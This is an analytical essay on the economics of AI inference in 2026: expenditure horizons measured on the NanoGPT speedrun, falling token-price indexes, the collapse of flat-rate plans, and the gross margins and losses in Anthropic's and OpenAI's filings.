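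In early February 2026, before Denain's reply, Ord answered readers' questions in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. He said METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher inference spending, since a benchmark that ignores cost would not show costs "exploding". He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027 onwards, so continued growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against his forecast.

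### Harder and more open-ended work

METR's time-horizon tasks have a pass mark, but research often has none because a result can always be improved. The useful comparison is then how much improvement the same money buys from an agent or a person. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the two make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

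METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR calculated that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

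Six models then worked on the problem, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster at METR's estimated rate. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

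Experiments on rented chips accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so even free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by only 10–30%. METR thought its set-up wasted experiments, but expected similar horizons from a more efficient one because the agents ran out of good ideas.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
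|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle estimate may well be too low. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the interviewed contributors reported on average for the records METR asked about. Stronger models have also come out since the test.

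The UK AI Security Institute study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) helps explain why bills can rise as models improve. The researchers gave successive OpenAI and Anthropic models budgets of millions of tokens per task. They separated three kinds of improvement: solving tasks that earlier models could not (reach), solving the same tasks more consistently (reliability), and solving them with fewer tokens (efficiency).

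Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, and reliability improved on five. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear gain on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Greater reliability lowers the cost per success. But the average bill can rise even when every older task gets cheaper, because greater reach means customers start paying for hard tasks that no earlier model could finish.

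The study also found that the value of a large token budget depends on the work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points to the average score. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added nearly 12 points, though the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. A customer buying routine programming therefore has much less reason to pay for a large budget than one working on research-level mathematics.

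## Who pays: customers' bills, flat-rate plans and AI company margins

A company's AI bill can double while the cost of each task halves. Suppose it pays for 100 tasks a month at $1 each. The price then falls to 50 cents and the company finds 400 tasks worth doing, so its bill rises from $100 to $200. Soaring bills are therefore weak evidence that the cost per task has risen.

Many reports from 2026 give AI spending but not the cost per task. Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* describes how Uber used up its annual AI budget in a few weeks, and how Anthropic raised its estimate of a developer's spending from $6 to $13 per active day. We can't work out the cost per task from either figure, because we don't know how much more work the models were doing. The same article quotes Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, who said computing cost his team far more than its employees did. But his team develops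 models, so its bill probably includes training as well as inference.

### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. People in the AI industry now apply this reasoning to tokens. If the price per token halves, total spending rises only if use more than doubles.

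Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox on X in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap model was alarming investors. He wrote that as AI becomes more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". His example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but OpenAI's list prices fell only four- to sixfold between the launches of those two models.

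Both men predicted more use. That doesn't necessarily mean customers would spend more, and AI companies' revenue depends on what customers spend.

### Prices, use and spending in 2026

Two indexes track the average price customers actually pay per token. Silicon Data's index weights models by how many tokens customers buy. Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending, bases its index on what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that both had fallen by about half.

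| Index | Peak price per million tokens | Fall by late October 2026 | Growth in use needed to keep spending level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | $2.07, late May | 54% | 2.2-fold |
| Ramp | $1.22, late February | 48% | 1.9-fold |

According to Ramp, business spending on tokens stayed flat in August and September while usage kept rising. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said this had never happened before. In those two months, usage grew just fast enough to offset the fall in price.

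The AI companies' own results look stronger. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter. Anthropic's rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%, to $17 billion, despite price cuts. The company estimates that the cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

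Ramp's data and these results can both be right. If customers spent $2 billion in April, $3 billion in May, $3.5 billion in June and then $4.2 billion a month from July to September, quarterly spending would rise 48% even though monthly spending stopped growing after July. Ramp's data also excludes consumers and businesses that don't use its software.

It is harder to say how much of the growth came from lower prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits new models and agents as well as price cuts, so customers might have bought many of the extra tokens even at the old prices.

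The indexes can also fall without any task getting cheaper. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, told Phillips that longer agent sessions were lowering the average price because much of their input comes from the cache. In the earlier worked example, the chat answer costs $6 per million tokens and the cached agent costs 57 cents. A customer who switched from the chat answer to the agent would pay about 90% less per token at the same list prices, but the cost per task would rise more than 190-fold, from $0.006 to $1.16.

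### Customers trade down

In the spring of 2026, some companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by the summer many employers were trying to save money instead. Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards, and other companies made cheaper models the default.

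In Ramp's data, the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The top 1% of spenders, who bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August but still spent about $7,200 per employee per month.

Steve Hou of Silicon Data attributes part of the price fall to customers switching to open models. Such switching can't explain much of the fall in Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. The fall in the index has to come from the two companies' own price cuts, their cheaper models and cached tokens.

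Investors worry because they paid for data centres expecting AI spending to keep growing fast. Goldman Sachs expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. Morgan Stanley warned that up to $300 billion of bonds could be vulnerable if token prices fall, because some borrowers built data centres before they had tenants. Kharazian called the trend a "crack in the AI thesis", though it is based on only two flat months.

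### Why flat-rate plans broke

On a flat-rate plan, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee and the seller bears the cost of every extra token. In an August 2025 essay, *Tokens Are Getting More Expensive*, Ethan Ding, who runs a data-analysis start-up, explained why he thought such plans would fail. Founders had sold subscriptions at thin margins or a loss because they expected model prices to fall tenfold a year. Ding argued that those price drops apply to old models, while users move to the newest one as soon as it comes out. The newest model usually costs about the same per token as the last one, and it uses more tokens on each request. He calculated that a $20 subscription could not cover even one $1 research report a day. Companies kept their flat-rate plans anyway, because the first to charge by use would lose customers to the rest.

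The 2026 data support the first half of his argument. Models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). But the newest model isn't necessarily the most expensive. Kharazian found businesses moving to mid-range models that are also updated often, such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Ding's users had no reason to economise because the best model costs nothing extra on a flat plan, but many employers choose cheaper models once they pay by the token.

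Cursor, a programming tool that buys access to AI models from companies such as Anthropic, changed its $20 monthly plan in June 2025. It replaced the plan's 500 fast requests a month with $20 worth of usage at the model makers' list prices. Some customers then ran up unexpected charges, and in July Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

Later that month Anthropic announced weekly limits on its own subscriptions. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and said one person on the $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. If that figure values tokens at list price, serving that person cost Anthropic less. The same usage would have cost Cursor more, because the price it paid for tokens included the model maker's margin.

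The table uses illustrative figures to show how a few heavy users can make a flat-rate plan unprofitable. A light user costs $60 a month to serve, and a heavy user costs $2,000.

| Illustrative $200 plan | Average cost per user | Profit or loss per user |
|---|---|---|
| 5% heavy users | $157 | $43 profit |
| 10% heavy users | $254 | $54 loss |
| 10% heavy users; tokens cost half as much, but heavy users use three times as many | $327 | $127 loss |
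| 10% heavy users, with limits that hold each to $600 | $114 | $86 profit |

The plan breaks even when heavy users make up about 7% of the total. Raising the fee may not help, because light users get the least for their money and are likely to leave first, which would raise the share of heavy users. The third row is Ding's scenario, in which the plan loses money even though tokens get cheaper.

Agents greatly increased how much heavy users consume, because an agent can run all night while a person can read only so many chat answers in a day. Tom's Hardware's *The enduring paradox of the AI economy* gives the example of a business question that costs $1 for an agent to answer. If a dashboard repeats the question every 15 minutes, the bill is $2,880 a month.

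The same article reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and most of their rivals moved their main products to usage-based billing in April 2026 and tightened the limits on fixed-rate plans. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had charged by the request, so a long agent job could cost the customer as little as a short question. Companies still charge flat fees, but these are a smaller part of the business. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and usage charges brought in the rest.

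Usage-based billing protects the seller, but the customer now pays for failed attempts and badly designed agents. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like enterprise customers to pay only for completed work. OpenAI would then bear the cost of failures, and customers' bills would show roughly the cost per success.

### Whether AI companies sell below cost

People in this debate often confuse list price, serving cost, gross margin and total loss. Suppose a company sells tokens with a list price of $120 for $100 after discounts. Running the models to serve those customers costs $45, so its gross margin is 55%. If it also spends $90 on research, training and everything else, it loses $35 overall, even though it makes money on the tokens it sells.

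Ed Zitron, a critic of AI companies' finances, argues that the companies lose money on inference itself and that more use increases their losses. In November 2025 he published figures from leaked documents showing that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference at Microsoft in the first nine months of that year. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, he later obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified.

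Those accounts don't support the simplest version of his case. Revenue was $13.07 billion, and RTTNews' *OpenAI revenue surges to 13 bln but losses continue to mount* gives the cost of revenue as $7.5 billion, which implies a gross margin of 43%. Research and development cost far more, at $19.18 billion. But the leaked figure for nine months of inference is larger than the cost of revenue for the whole year. If both are right, OpenAI must have recorded some of its inference under other headings, such as research or marketing. Some of that inference could be researchers running models for their own work, but if it includes answering free users, the true gross margin is lower than 43%.

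Two key variables for Anthropic's margin, according to 22V Research (2026), are the average token price, which it expects to fall, and the share of computing that earns money, which it expects to rise. Muppidi reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that both companies' gross margins were lower than they had forecast.

AI companies are usually said to profit from serving customers and to lose money because of research and training. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was "profitable on inference", and DeepSeek's published serving costs suggest the same. If models under six months old earn most of a company's revenue, however, the company can't stop training for long, so training is a regular cost of staying in business even though it doesn't count towards the gross margin.

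### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public, in October 2026 and added third-quarter results in November. A month earlier, Gruber (2026) had written in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the company spread stories about being profitable but wouldn't say so in writing. The S-1 reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter.

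Compute and infrastructure expense is the closest of these figures to a serving cost, but it also includes training. The first-quarter expense below is the nine-month total minus the later quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of that expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
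| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's combined expense for serving and training was 58% of revenue in the third quarter. Serving alone can't have cost more than that, so at least 42% of revenue was left after serving, before other direct costs. This is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic, taken as a whole, sells inference for less than the computing costs. In early 2025, it earned only about 40 cents per dollar it spent on compute. That doesn't show whether serving lost money then, because training could account for the whole shortfall.

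The largest missing cost is probably what Anthropic pays its sales partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, which account for over 40% of Anthropic's revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the company doesn't reveal what it pays each partner. If the partners kept 30% of those sales (an arbitrary figure), they would take about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue and still leave it a margin of almost 30%.

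In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo cites a much higher margin to counter the sceptics. The 85% figure can't account for all of Anthropic's computing costs, which alone were about half of revenue even in the second quarter.

The sceptics have a better case on the trend. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and the company swung to an operating loss of $567 million. In its filing, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $2 billion of charges for matching donations and $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. If the short-notice computing cost about one and a half times the long-term rate, that premium alone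 would explain the fall in revenue per dollar of compute. Margins therefore shrank as use grew, but possibly because Anthropic had reserved too little capacity rather than because each task had become unprofitable to serve.

Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it is, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Over nine months it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, about 4% of revenue. Its net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and other financing as the company's value rose, which is unrelated to the cost of tokens.

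### What OpenAI's loss can't show

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation and isn't the same as cash spent, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The loss grew by $0.8 billion from the previous quarter because costs rose by more than revenue did, but it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

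OpenAI's third-quarter loss is consistent with both sides' accounts, because it doesn't show whether the company makes money on a typical task. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a gross margin of 39% for the first quarter of 2026. If the margin was still 39% in the third quarter, OpenAI spent $6.1 billion on serving its models and $14.8 billion on everything else. If the margin had fallen to zero, it spent $10 billion on serving and $10.9 billion on everything else. The loss is the same in both cases.

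Comparing the two companies' margins can also mislead. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. A company-wide margin can also hide a product that loses money, such as a flat-rate plan with too many heavy users.

Falling prices could hurt Anthropic more in future, because its revenue and margin depend on prices it can't fix in advance, while much of its computing bill is already set. It has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If token prices fall faster than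 use grows, Anthropic will have less revenue to cover those payments.
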